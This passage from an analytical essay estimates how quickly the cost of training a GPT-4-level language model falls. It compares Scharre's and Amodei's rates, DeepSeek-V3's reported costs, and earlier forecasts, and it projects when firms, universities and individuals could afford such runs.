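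The projected cost for 2026 ranges widely, from $24,000 to $1.1 million. The range looks much narrower in years, because the cost reaches $250,000 between early 2025 and the start of 2028. Scharre observes the same pattern in the rising cost of frontier models. His high and low estimates for 2030 each differ from his middle estimate by a factor of about ten, but the dates at which costs pass a given milestone shift by only one to three years.

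### Waits from a starting cost of $100 million

The table below starts from $100 million in mid-2022 instead of Scharre's $50 million. OpenAI's chief executive gave this round figure, and it leaves some room for the higher prices and failed attempts a newcomer would face. Starting from $50 million would make each date six months earlier at Scharre's rates, eight months earlier at the slow rate, or three months earlier at the fast rate.

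Each cell gives the wait in years and then the calendar year. Two years separated by a slash mean the date falls within a month of New Year. All rows except the first combine the stated gain from methods with a chip factor of 1.39.

| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly cost factor | Firm, $10 million | University, $1 million | Individual, $10,000 | Individual, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | 1.39 | 7.0 (2029) | 14.0 (2036) | 27.9 (2050) | 34.9 (2057) |
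| 1.68 (halving every 16 months) | 2.34 | 2.7 (2025) | 5.4 (2027/28) | 10.8 (2033) | 13.5 (2035/36) |
| 2 (slow) | 2.78 | 2.3 (2024) | 4.5 (2026/27) | 9.0 (2031) | 11.3 (2033) |
| 2.69 (Scharre) | 3.74 | 1.7 (2024) | 3.5 (2025/26) | 7.0 (2029) | 8.7 (2031) |
| 3 (middle) | 4.17 | 1.6 (2024) | 3.2 (2025) | 6.4 (2028/29) | 8.1 (2030) |
| 10 (fast) | 13.9 | 0.9 (2023) | 1.7 (2024) | 3.5 (2025/26) | 4.4 (2026) |
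| 16 (median catch-up rate) | 22 | 0.7 (2023) | 1.5 (2023/24) | 3.0 (2025) | 3.7 (2026) |

The evidence on language models best supports the slow, middle and fast rates. The outer limits are the 16-month halving, which comes from Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers, and the 16-fold gain, which is the median in Scher's analysis of catch-up progress.

The table has no column for the state because its $100 million budget covers the training run in mid-2022. A government with a smaller budget can use the column for that amount. With $10 million, for example, it waits as long as the firm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that this is not enough to support the strong case for sovereign AI.

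As a rough comparison for the table, the same paper estimates that reproducing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost between $1 million and $10 million in 2026. At the slow rate, a cost of $50 million falls to $2.3 million in three years, which fits the estimate. At Scharre's rates it falls to $950,000, which is slightly too low, although these rates fit if the model originally cost $90 million. The paper's cost ranges are too broad to rule out the slow rate or Scharre's rates, but the fast rate would reduce $50 million to less than $20,000, which clearly doesn't fit.

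In the first row, chips improve but methods do not. The later dates in that row are unrealistic because they require chips to keep improving until the 2050s. If chip progress ended in about 2031, as in one of Scharre's scenarios, the run would still cost $5 million, which the firm could afford but the university never could. Universities and individuals therefore depend almost entirely on better methods to make the run affordable.

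The middle row gives dates for Times 1, 2 and 3, which Pilz and colleagues left undated. If the mid-size firm stands for their secondary actor, Time 1 is mid-2022, when OpenAI reached the capability, Time 2 is early 2024, when it spread to mid-size firms, and Time 3 is the end of 2028, when it reaches an individual with $10,000. The second interval is about three times as long as the first because the cost must fall tenfold for the firm and a further thousandfold for the individual.

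The table assumes that chip prices follow their long-run trend, but renters in late 2026 pay more than the trend implies. At the October transaction price, a renter paid about 1.7 times the projected cost, which delays the date by four or five months at the middle rate. For a small customer paying $4.50 an hour, the delay is almost nine months, which moves the university's date from late 2025 to mid-2026.

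### The twelve-year estimate

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) made a similar calculation before Scharre, in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, and got a much later date than his rates imply. They were studying fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose and costs far less than training one from scratch. They worried that cheap fine-tuning of open-weight models would help people do harm. A critic could reply that it makes little difference, because training from scratch is also getting cheaper and everyone will soon be able to do it anyway.

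To test this reply, they took $100 million as the cost of GPT-4 and halved it every nine months until it reached $1,000:

0.5^(*t*/9) × 10⁸ = 10³

Here *t* is in months. The solution is 149 months, or about twelve and a half years, which they round to "about 12 years". They argue that this much time would be extremely useful for preparing defences, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, or for strengthening liability rules.

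The nine-month halving time comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, which measured only the gains from better methods. Chan and colleagues applied this rate to the whole cost of training and so left out the falling price of computing. With cheaper computing included, the cost falls by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 2.5, and the wait shortens to a little over nine years, close to the 8.7 years at Scharre's rates. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two projections therefore comes from this omission.

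The wait also depends on the budget. Someone with $10,000 instead of $1,000 would wait ten years under the original assumption and just over seven with cheaper chips. The reply to the critic still holds, though less strongly, because seven to nine years is a long time to be able to afford fine-tuning but not training from scratch.

### How much an error in each input matters

If the starting cost or the budget is wrong by a factor of *k*, every actor's date moves by the same amount, ln *k* ÷ ln *r*.

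*Report on Frontier Model Training* puts OpenAI's total investment in GPT-4 at about $500 million but the rent for the final run at about $60 million, on the long rental terms that big laboratories get. Using the first figure instead of the second makes the model more than eight times as expensive but delays every actor by only 18 months at the middle rate. A tenfold error shifts the date by about 19 months.

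Scharre points out that doubling the starting cost only doubles the projected cost at any later date, whereas an error in the rate of decline compounds each year. After four years, a run that started at $100 million would cost $1.7 million at the slow rate and $2,700 at the fast one, a difference of more than 600-fold.

Whether the budget or the rate of algorithmic progress matters more depends on the actor. If algorithmic progress is 2.25-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the individual with $10,000 is delayed as much as if the budget were cut to $1,000. To delay the firm as much as a tenfold smaller budget would, algorithmic progress would have to be below 1.5-fold a year, which is lower than even the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured in their very small runs. An analyst who wants a better date for firms should therefore find out what they can spend, while a better estimate of algorithmic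 progress would be more useful for individuals.

The chip rate affects the dates least. Replacing 1.39 with the slowest recent estimate, 1.30, or the fastest, 1.49, moves the individual's date by about four months in either direction and the firm's by about one month.

### Why individuals have the widest range

A tenfold fall in cost takes 2.25 years at the slow rate and 0.87 years at the fast rate, a difference of about 1.4 years. Starting from $100 million, the cost must fall tenfold once to come within the firm's budget, twice for the university's, and four times for the individual's $10,000. The gap between the slow and fast dates therefore grows from 1.4 years for the firm to 5.5 years for the individual.

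Cheaper models have narrower ranges for the same reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* quotes an estimate that GPT-3's training run cost $2.1 million, little more than two steps above $10,000. The individual's slow and fast dates for GPT-3 would be only about three years apart.

A single constant rate is also least believable for individuals, because some methods save less in small runs. The formula can handle this if the analyst calculates the wait in stages. Suppose that the cost falls at the middle rate until it reaches $1 million and at the slow rate after that:

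3.2 years + 4.5 years = 7.7 years

The individual's date then moves from the end of 2028 to early 2030, and the date for someone with $1,000 moves from 2030 to 2032. The university's date doesn't change. The $1 million at which the rate changes is arbitrary, since nobody has measured where the slowdown would begin, but a delay of about a year seems more likely than none.

Individuals can shorten the wait by pooling their money. Chan and colleagues describe methods for training on many separate computers with slow connections between them, which let a group share the cost but raise the total. In one experiment they cite, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. If a hundred people contributed $10,000 each and the cost rose in proportion to the training time, they could afford the GPT-4-level run after 3.6 to 4.1 years at the middle rate,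 some time in 2026. Each of them alone would wait 6.4 years. This assumes that the slowdown would be no worse for a much larger run, and that a hundred people could agree on what to train.

### Giving a range instead of one year

A range should reflect the budget and the starting cost as well as the rate. The next table is centred on the middle rate and shows how many years each input could move the date. The budget for each class of actor varies across its range, except the individual's, which varies only downwards, to $1,000, because people who can spend much more belong with firms. The starting cost varies from $40 million to $160 million, and the annual gain from methods varies from 2-fold to 10-fold.

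| Actor | Date at the middle rate | Shift from budget | Shift from starting cost | Shift from rate | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size firm | Early 2024 | −1.1 to +2.1 | −0.6 to +0.3 | −0.7 to +0.6 | 2022 to 2026 |
| University | Late 2025 | −0.8 to +1.1 | −0.6 to +0.3 | −1.5 to +1.3 | 2023 to 2027 |
| Individual | End of 2028 | 0 to +1.6 | −0.6 to +0.3 | −2.9 to +2.6 | 2025 to 2031 |

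The last column uses Scharre's rule for independent errors to combine the shifts, separately for early and late dates. For the university, the late shifts are 1.1, 0.3 and 1.3 years. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.7 years, which puts the late end of the range in mid-2027. Taking the worst value of every input would give 2029, but that requires a small budget, a high starting cost and slow progress all at once.

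These ranges combine published intervals with rough judgements, especially about budgets, so they are not 95% confidence intervals. They also assume that past rates will continue in some form. Better data on old models cannot remove the uncertainty about whether those rates will continue, which Scharre lists separately from the uncertainty about what they were.

A projection should therefore give the budget and the assumed rates along with the dates, so that others can check and adjust it. An example is "A university with $1 million for the final run can afford a GPT-4-level model between 2023 and 2027, if computing and methods improve at roughly their past rates." An official preparing for misuse should use the early end of the range, while a university deciding whether to wait for cheaper training should budget for the late end.

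## The industry claim that costs fall about fourfold a year

Scharre's yearly cost factor of 3.74 comes from public data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of training a model of a given quality now falls by a similar factor, "maybe ~4x/year". He wrote this in January 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its V3 model, to argue that V3 was cheap but not surprisingly so. Commentators were comparing V3's reported training cost of under $6 million with the billions that American companies spend.

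If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall tenfold in 20 months instead of 21. An individual with $10,000 could then afford a GPT-4-level run about four months earlier than at Scharre's rates.

### What the figure includes

Amodei describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers". An improvement with a multiplier of 2 lets a developer spend $5 million on a result that used to cost $10 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, many with a multiplier of about 1.2, some with about 2, and a very few with about 10. A company that found two improvements with a multiplier of 2 in a year, or about eight with a multiplier of 1.2, would cut its costs about fourfold.

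Amodei's estimate starts from a 2020 paper by his team, which put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year. He says this rate has probably risen a lot since, and that it excludes better hardware and more efficient use of it. The paper is almost certainly Hernandez and Brown's, because their halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a 1.68-fold gain a year. If so, it measured image classifiers, not language models. Multiplying 1.68 by a chip gain of 1.39 a year gives only 2.3. To reach fourfold, the remaining factor of 1.7 has to come from faster algorithmic progress and more efficient use of hardware, and Amodei published no data on either.

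His wording leaves some doubt about whether the 4 includes hardware. But he says that new generations of chips have the same effect as better methods, and later in the essay he calls the 4 a trend in cost. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he again spoke of a "4x cost decrease per year", "give or take". The most natural reading is therefore that the 4 covers the whole yearly fall in cost, hardware included.

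Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), instead takes the fourfold claim to be about algorithms and software. Over seven years that would mean a 16,000-fold gain, which he finds absurd. If the fourfold rate includes chips, they account for about tenfold over seven years, which still leaves 1,600-fold for everything else. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, amount to less than tenfold. He allows for further gains from better data and from methods for handling long texts. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, in which case the seven-year total would be smaller.

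Byrnes also suspects double-counting. In one of his examples, a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company may count this as a multiplier of 1.5. A university that trains an older model on a small cluster never had the problem, so the fix does not lower its costs. A commenter on the post collected published utilisation figures for large runs between 2019 and 2025. They range from 30% to 55% with no steady rise, which suggests that much of this engineering only keeps up with growing clusters.

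An analyst who uses Amodei's figure should not multiply it by a separate gain from chips, because the figure probably already includes that gain. Multiplying the two would give a factor of 5.6 a year and make the estimated date when an individual can afford to train a past frontier model 15 months earlier.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage of training and calculates the cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

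| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion word fragments | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar figures are therefore estimates of what the GPU hours were worth, and DeepSeek may have paid more or less. At $2.74 an hour, the transaction price for an H100 in October 2026, the same hours would cost $7.6 million.

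Some people doubted that the hours could be so few. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no sign of under-reporting. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment, so the usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported hours imply a utilisation of only about 23% for that much computation, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had taken so long. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours by applying general scaling formulas to the model's size. These checks show that the figures are consistent with one another but do not prove them. As Amodei points out, anyone can verify the size of an open-weight model but not how much text its developer trained it on.

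Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that it performed comparably or worse. If Llama 3.1 was as inefficient for its time as Shah argued in the dispute over catch-up progress, this ratio exaggerates the general rate of progress.

Most of the criticism was about what the $5.576 million leaves out. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to measure its effect. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, by a member of the team that trains the open OLMo models, estimates that the experiments before the main run used two to four times the computation reported for V3. Including them would raise the total to between $17 million and $28 million, still without salaries.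 The estimate is plausible, since AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

Other critics counted the whole company's spending. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers and that operating them cost $944 million. Only part of that spending can belong to V3, because DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two also use them for trading, answering users and other research. Interconnects estimates that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year.

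PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the claim that DeepSeek could train such a model for $5.58 million "misleading" because the figure left out research and experiments. That seems unfair to DeepSeek, which had said in its report that the figure excluded them. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* more reasonably blames the investors who compared the cost of one final run with American companies' much broader totals. DeepSeek's narrow figure is the right one for estimating the year in which a model becomes affordable, because the $50 million for GPT-4 and the reference budgets also cover only the final run.

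But a newcomer could not have repeated the run for that price at the time. DeepSeek published the trained model and a detailed description of its methods but not its training data or full code. According to Interconnects, others would be able to train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million only "in a few years", and until then would have to hire expensive people to solve the same problems again.

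### Whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

Amodei compared V3 with GPT-4o and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At a fourfold fall a year, he wrote, a model as good as these should by January 2025 have cost a third to a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 to be worse than them by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, which means that the American companies could have matched it with about half the spending. The two factors multiply:

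4 × 2 = 8

It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The first factor is a little too high. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and he puts the gap between the models at 7 to 10 months. A fall of fourfold a year over that gap gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, so the expected saving is 4.5 to 6.4 times rather than 8. He says that Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and the same trend gives a factor of 2.8 to 4 over that longer period.

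The second factor is a judgement, and Amodei thought it generous to V3. DeepSeek's own tests support a smaller gap. V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Sonnet overall. It did better than both in mathematics, slightly worse than Sonnet in software engineering, and worse than both on factual questions in English. Amodei found Sonnet much better at real-world coding, a difference that benchmarks may not capture. Nobody has shown how to convert these mixed results into a factor of 2 in cost.

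Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories does not support Amodei's factor of 2, although six months at fourfold a year gives the same number. The estimate is about software efficiency, or how much more computation DeepSeek needed for the same result, while Amodei's factor is about how far V3's results fell short of Sonnet's.

He also gives no exact cost for Sonnet, only "a few $10M's". The following table shows how the yearly rate changes with the cost assumed for Sonnet. It divides each assumed cost by V3's $5.576 million and converts the result to a yearly rate, using a gap of eight and a half months.

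| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yearly cost factor if V3 was twofold worse | Yearly cost factor if V3 was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2.3 | 6 |
| $30 million | 4.0 | 11 |
| $50 million | 8 | 22 |

V3's cost is consistent with a fourfold annual fall, but also with a much slower or faster one. The case that V3 was ordinary depends heavily on the factor of 2, without which V3 would have been ahead of a fourfold trend at all three prices. Amodei was also comparing two companies, so some of the difference may reflect how well each trains models rather than how much methods improved in between. His argument works as a reply to people who thought V3 had overturned the economics of AI, but it is poor evidence for the fourfold rate because he assumes that rate.

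Amodei had an interest in the answer, because his essay argues for stricter controls on chip exports to China, and a Chinese breakthrough on restricted chips would have suggested that the controls were futile. Anthropic also depends on investors who believe that large computing budgets are worth paying for. That interest has, if anything, grown now that Anthropic is going public. Fortune reported on its share prospectus in October 2026.

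DeepSeek had reason to prefer a low cost figure. Interconnects observes that a company short of chips would want to be known for doing more with less. Creative Strategies argues that American chief executives gain from quoting the highest plausible training costs. But a low figure for Sonnet helped Amodei, because it made V3's saving look smaller. These interests are a reason to want published data, but they do not show that either company's figures are wrong.

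### Why agreement with the public rate is weak confirmation

Amodei's guess of "maybe" 4 could hardly have contradicted Scharre's 3.74, which has a range of 2.6 to 6.7. The two numbers are also not fully independent. Hernandez and Brown's study, Amodei's likely starting point, was already well known to the researchers who later measured language models. Amodei follows his guess with a link to "another estimate", and Josephson notes that Amodei cites work by Epoch AI in the same passage, though for a point about spending. Scharre took both his rates from Epoch AI. More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cited its agreement with Amodei as a reason to believe that progress is fast. Each side has thus given the other some support without seeing all of its evidence.

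The rates also measure different things. Byrnes lists three that look alike. Epoch AI's rate, a halving of the training compute needed every 8 months, is based on errors in predicting text and excludes hardware. Amodei's fourfold yearly fall, which halves the cost every 6 months, probably includes hardware and whatever else Anthropic's staff count as a multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improves about threefold a year, but their rate is for running models rather than training them. Byrnes thinks the similarity is mostly a coincidence.

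Amodei's guess is still useful evidence, because he can see costs and experiments that outsiders cannot. He would presumably know if Anthropic's own costs were falling only 1.5-fold a year, or as much as 20-fold. His guess therefore makes such extreme rates less likely, at least for a leading company, but it doesn't help distinguish a threefold annual fall from a fivefold one.

### Where the savings go

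Amodei also argues that companies use cheaper training to build better models rather than to spend less. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company could get the 60% model for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million and, on the same curve, solve about 66%. He says companies choose the better model because a more capable one is worth so much more to them.

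This is the performance effect, and spending has followed the pattern he describes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recalled that his group first measured the benefits of scale when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, about the size of an academic grant. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs has since grown 2.4-fold a year. If each dollar also buys four times as much effective computation every year, the effective computation of the largest runs grows almost tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* also predicts that better methods will increase total spending, even as a share of the economy.

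Amodei goes too far when he says the savings go "entirely" into smarter models. His own example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a mid-sized model that beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, so Anthropic had used some of the gain to make a cheaper product.

The fall in cost is harder to observe because the leading companies prefer to put their savings into better models. They have little reason to train an old model again and publish what it cost. Evidence about the cost of a fixed capability therefore comes mostly from followers such as DeepSeek, or from small models that the leaders train for other purposes.

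### Later figures from developers

OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek do not seem to have published a yearly rate at which the cost of training to a fixed capability falls. Anthropic's safety policy contains an informal estimate that post-training, one part of the process, becomes three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for the estimate, and doubts that it was meant to be taken seriously. This rate should not be multiplied by Amodei's fourfold rate, which may already include some of the same gains.

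Developers have also released training figures for other individual models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, that training would cost $4.2 million, about a quarter less than V3. Calculating a rate of decline from these two costs would require knowing how much better or worse gpt-oss-120b is than V3.

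DeepSeek later reported that R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, cost $294,000 to train. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares this with the more than $100 million that Altman had mentioned for OpenAI's models. The comparison is misleading because the $294,000 covers only the additional training. Training V3 as well brings the total to about $5.9 million. TechSpot also reports that the run took 80 hours on 512 H800s, which would cost about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the reported cost must include other work or a higher price. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about $1 million for the same stage. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported $530,000 for the similar stage of its M1 model, which also started from a model it had already trained.

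The largest claimed declines are in the price of using models. Patel and colleagues write that the price of GPT-3-quality output has fallen 1,200-fold. R1 cost $2.20 per million word fragments of output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI attributes most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin, which a company can cut overnight even if the cost of training the model stays the same.

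## How earlier cost forecasts have turned out

To score a forecast of falling training costs, one first fixes the capability and chooses a test for it. The next step is to find the cheapest documented run that passed the test and check that its cost covers the same expenses as the forecast. If a capability cost *C*₀ at the start and *C*₁ after *t* years, the yearly cost factor is

*r* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*₁)^(1/*t*)

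Comparing the training costs of models with different capabilities can give a misleading rate of decline. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how to use Andrej Karpathy's software to train the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, for $20. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train the largest, which has 1.5 billion. Comparing these two prices gives a fall of 4.6-fold a year, which overstates the decline because the models differ in size. The same post gives a cost of about $2,000 for a GPT-3 model, but that version has 350 million parameters instead of 175 billion.

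The cheapest documented training run sets only an upper limit on what the capability costs. A single run at or below the forecast price shows that the forecast was achievable, but the forecast may still be right even if no such run has been documented.

### ImageNet, GPT-2 and GPT-3

The ImageNet classifier has the cleanest history because the target stayed the same. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists the lowest cost in each year of training a classifier to 93% accuracy. It fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021, which is 242-fold, or 3.9-fold a year. (The text gives a factor of 223, which doesn't match the prices but leads to the same rounded yearly rate.)

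Most of that fall came early. VentureBeat reported an analysis by ARK Invest, an American investment manager, which found that the cost of training an image classifier fell from around $1,000 in 2017 to around $10 in 2019. ARK concluded that training costs were falling tenfold a year. At that rate the classifier would have cost 10 cents in 2021, but the lowest price was 46 times that. From 2019 to 2021 the cost fell only about 1.5-fold a year. ARK and the AI Index may have chosen somewhat different runs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

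Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's own figures for the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 Karpathy reached a slightly better score for about $73, using a server with eight H100s for 3.04 hours. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

Some people instead give a starting cost of $50,000. One of them, a commenter in a Reddit thread started by furrypony2718, cites no source and adds that the staff who developed GPT-2 must have cost at least ten times as much. Karpathy's starting and final figures both leave out staff costs, so they can be compared with each other but are a poor guide to the cost of inventing a model.

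Karpathy reduced the cost of training a GPT-2-level model in several steps. In 2024 he trained the full-sized GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s at $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By October 2025 his nanochat project could slightly outperform GPT-2 after 12 hours at about $24 an hour, or $288, according to Willison's *nanochat* (2025). A leaderboard in Mintlify's copy of the project's documentation lists a later run of 2.76 hours, which would cost $66 at the same hourly price.

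The chip stayed the same from 2024 to January 2026, so the eightfold drop in hours came from better methods, better data and more efficient use of the hardware. The drop probably exaggerates the pace of progress in that period, because Karpathy reproduced the old model in 2024, whereas nanochat can use any design that reaches the score, including improvements that were already several years old.

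The 600-fold fall in cost over the full seven years can be roughly divided between chips and methods. At 40% utilisation, 24 H100-hours amount to about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 60 times less than the estimated 2 × 10²¹ for the original GPT-2. The rest is a tenfold gain in computation per dollar, which matches Scharre's chip rate over seven years. But the computation needed fell only about 1.8-fold a year, slower than the 2.7-fold he assumes. This supports using a slow rate for very small runs, where some of the best methods save less.

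GPT-3's cost history is the least certain. The $4.6 million figure is Li's estimate, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, of the price of a hypothetical run on rented V100s, Nvidia's chip before the A100, though people often describe it as OpenAI's cost. Li divided GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by a speed of 28 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which gives 355 chip-years, and applied a price of $1.50 per chip-hour. Li's total of 3.1 million chip-hours is plausible, since OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 V100s for almost 15 days, or about 3.6 million chip-hours. The hourly price is more doubtful, and other estimates of the run's cost range from $2.1 million to $12 million.

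In September 2022, Venigalla and Li estimated in *Mosaic LLMs* that training a model of GPT-3's quality on MosaicML's platform would cost about $450,000. If the starting cost was $4.6 million, the cost fell tenfold in 2.3 years, or 2.7-fold a year. The other starting costs give annual declines of 1.9-fold to 4.1-fold.

The two prices also cover different things, since MosaicML's included software and some engineering, while Li's was for computing alone. SemiAnalysis calculated that the computing for MosaicML's model would cost $326,000 if everything went well, which would make the fall 3.1-fold a year. A better balance of parameters and data accounted for a factor of 2.9 in the total fall, by reducing the computation needed. MosaicML planned to train 30 billion parameters on 610 billion word fragments, instead of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion fragments.

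"GPT-3 quality" was itself a forecast, because MosaicML had not yet finished training the model. Venigalla and Li put both designs into a published scaling law, which predicted an error of 2.071 for the new model and 2.078 for GPT-3. MosaicML later said that its finished 30-billion-parameter model surpassed the original GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023). That makes the prediction more credible, but MosaicML was judging its own product, and the finished model may not have followed the $450,000 plan.

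| Capability | First cost | Later cost | Yearly cost factor | Same quality test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, 93% accuracy | $1,113 (2017) | $4.59 (2021) | 3.9 | Yes, the original target |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (January 2026) | 2.5 | Yes, but a test from after GPT-2's release |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | $4.6 million (2020) | $450,000 (September 2022) | 2.7 | No, a predicted error |

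Karpathy compares models with GPT-2 using the CORE score, which combines 22 evaluations. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and the $73 model scores 0.2585. Working towards a single score can improve that score more than anything else, so the $73 model may be worse than GPT-2 in ways that CORE doesn't measure.

When MosaicML asked Twitter and LinkedIn users in 2022 what it would cost to train a GPT-3-quality model, most guessed more than the company's own price. About 80% guessed more than $500,000, and about 60% guessed more than $1 million.

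### Forecasts for GPT-4 by the end of 2024

In a report for the think tank CNAS, Scharre projected that training a GPT-4-level model would cost $4 million in 2024. The best-documented low-cost training run that year was DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.6 million. Scharre's projected cost fell to $5.6 million in about March 2024, but DeepSeek finished the model in December, so by this measure the projection was about ten months early.

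That reading is harsh, because V3 was better than the original GPT-4. Scharre's projection for the end of 2024 was about $1.9 million, a third of V3's $5.6 million cost. The projection was exactly right if DeepSeek could have stopped at GPT-4's level for that amount. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of its R1 reasoning model, and the $5.6 million excludes the cost of developing that model.

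David Friedberg, an investor, made a bolder forecast on the *All-In* podcast in June 2023. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks the hosts' predictions, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had spent $400 million on training GPT-4 and that the same training could be done for $5 million to $10 million in 18 months. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost exactly 18 months later at a cost within his range, so the website counts the prediction as right, despite doubts about the $400 million figure.

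Friedberg's forecast was right about the price and the date, but the reasoning behind it was poor. He got the price right because he overestimated both GPT-4's cost and how far it would fall. His starting figure of $400 million is about eight times the usual estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's final run. It matches the leaked total for OpenAI's computing and data in 2022, so he may have confused the two. Going from $400 million to $5–10 million takes a 40- to 80-fold fall (he called it 100-fold), but the actual fall from $50 million to V3's cost was ninefold. Applying his reduction to $50 million would have given a forecast of $0.6–1.3 million, too low by a factor of four to nine.

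The yearly fall in cost that Friedberg forecast depends on the starting date. Counted from June 2023, it was 12- to 19-fold, which looks far too fast. Counted from mid-2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, it was 4.4- to 5.8-fold, which is only somewhat too fast. The fall from $50 million to DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million, also counted from mid-2022, was 2.4-fold a year, or more if one allows for V3's higher quality.

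Chan and colleagues' twelve-year estimate can be checked in the same way, though it still has about eight years to run. If their $100 million cost halves every nine months from mid-2022, it reaches about $10 million at the end of 2024. DeepSeek spent little more than half of that on a better model, so costs have so far fallen faster than Chan and colleagues estimated, as one would expect given that their calculation left out cheaper chips. These comparisons are not independent, however, because they all rely on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

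### Scharre's $250,000 for 2026

No developer seems to have published the cost of a GPT-4-level training run at or near $250,000, so the figure has to be compared with an estimate. A good model to base one on is gpt-oss-20b, the small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI found that it took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, which used 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 220,000 hours for that, which would cost $440,000 at $2 an hour or $600,000 at the October 2026 price of $2.74.

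Scharre's curve projected a cost of about $840,000 at the time OpenAI released the model, and the run cost nearly 50% less than that. Repeating the run in October 2026 would cost more than twice his projection for 2026, because the curve has kept falling while rents have risen. A run with newer methods should be cheaper. If methods became twice as efficient in the year after the release, it would cost about $300,000 at October 2026 prices, or $200,000 if they became three times as efficient. The projection is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. All of these costs are well within Scharre's range of $24,000 to $1.1 million.

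The verdict also depends on whether gpt-oss-20b counts as a GPT-4-level model. It writes out its reasoning before it answers and does very well in mathematics and coding, but it is too small to store as many facts as GPT-4. It would therefore match GPT-4 in a comparison based mainly on reasoning but might fall short in one based on factual recall. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the model learned from the output of stronger models. A newcomer without access to such output might have to pay more to train a comparable model.

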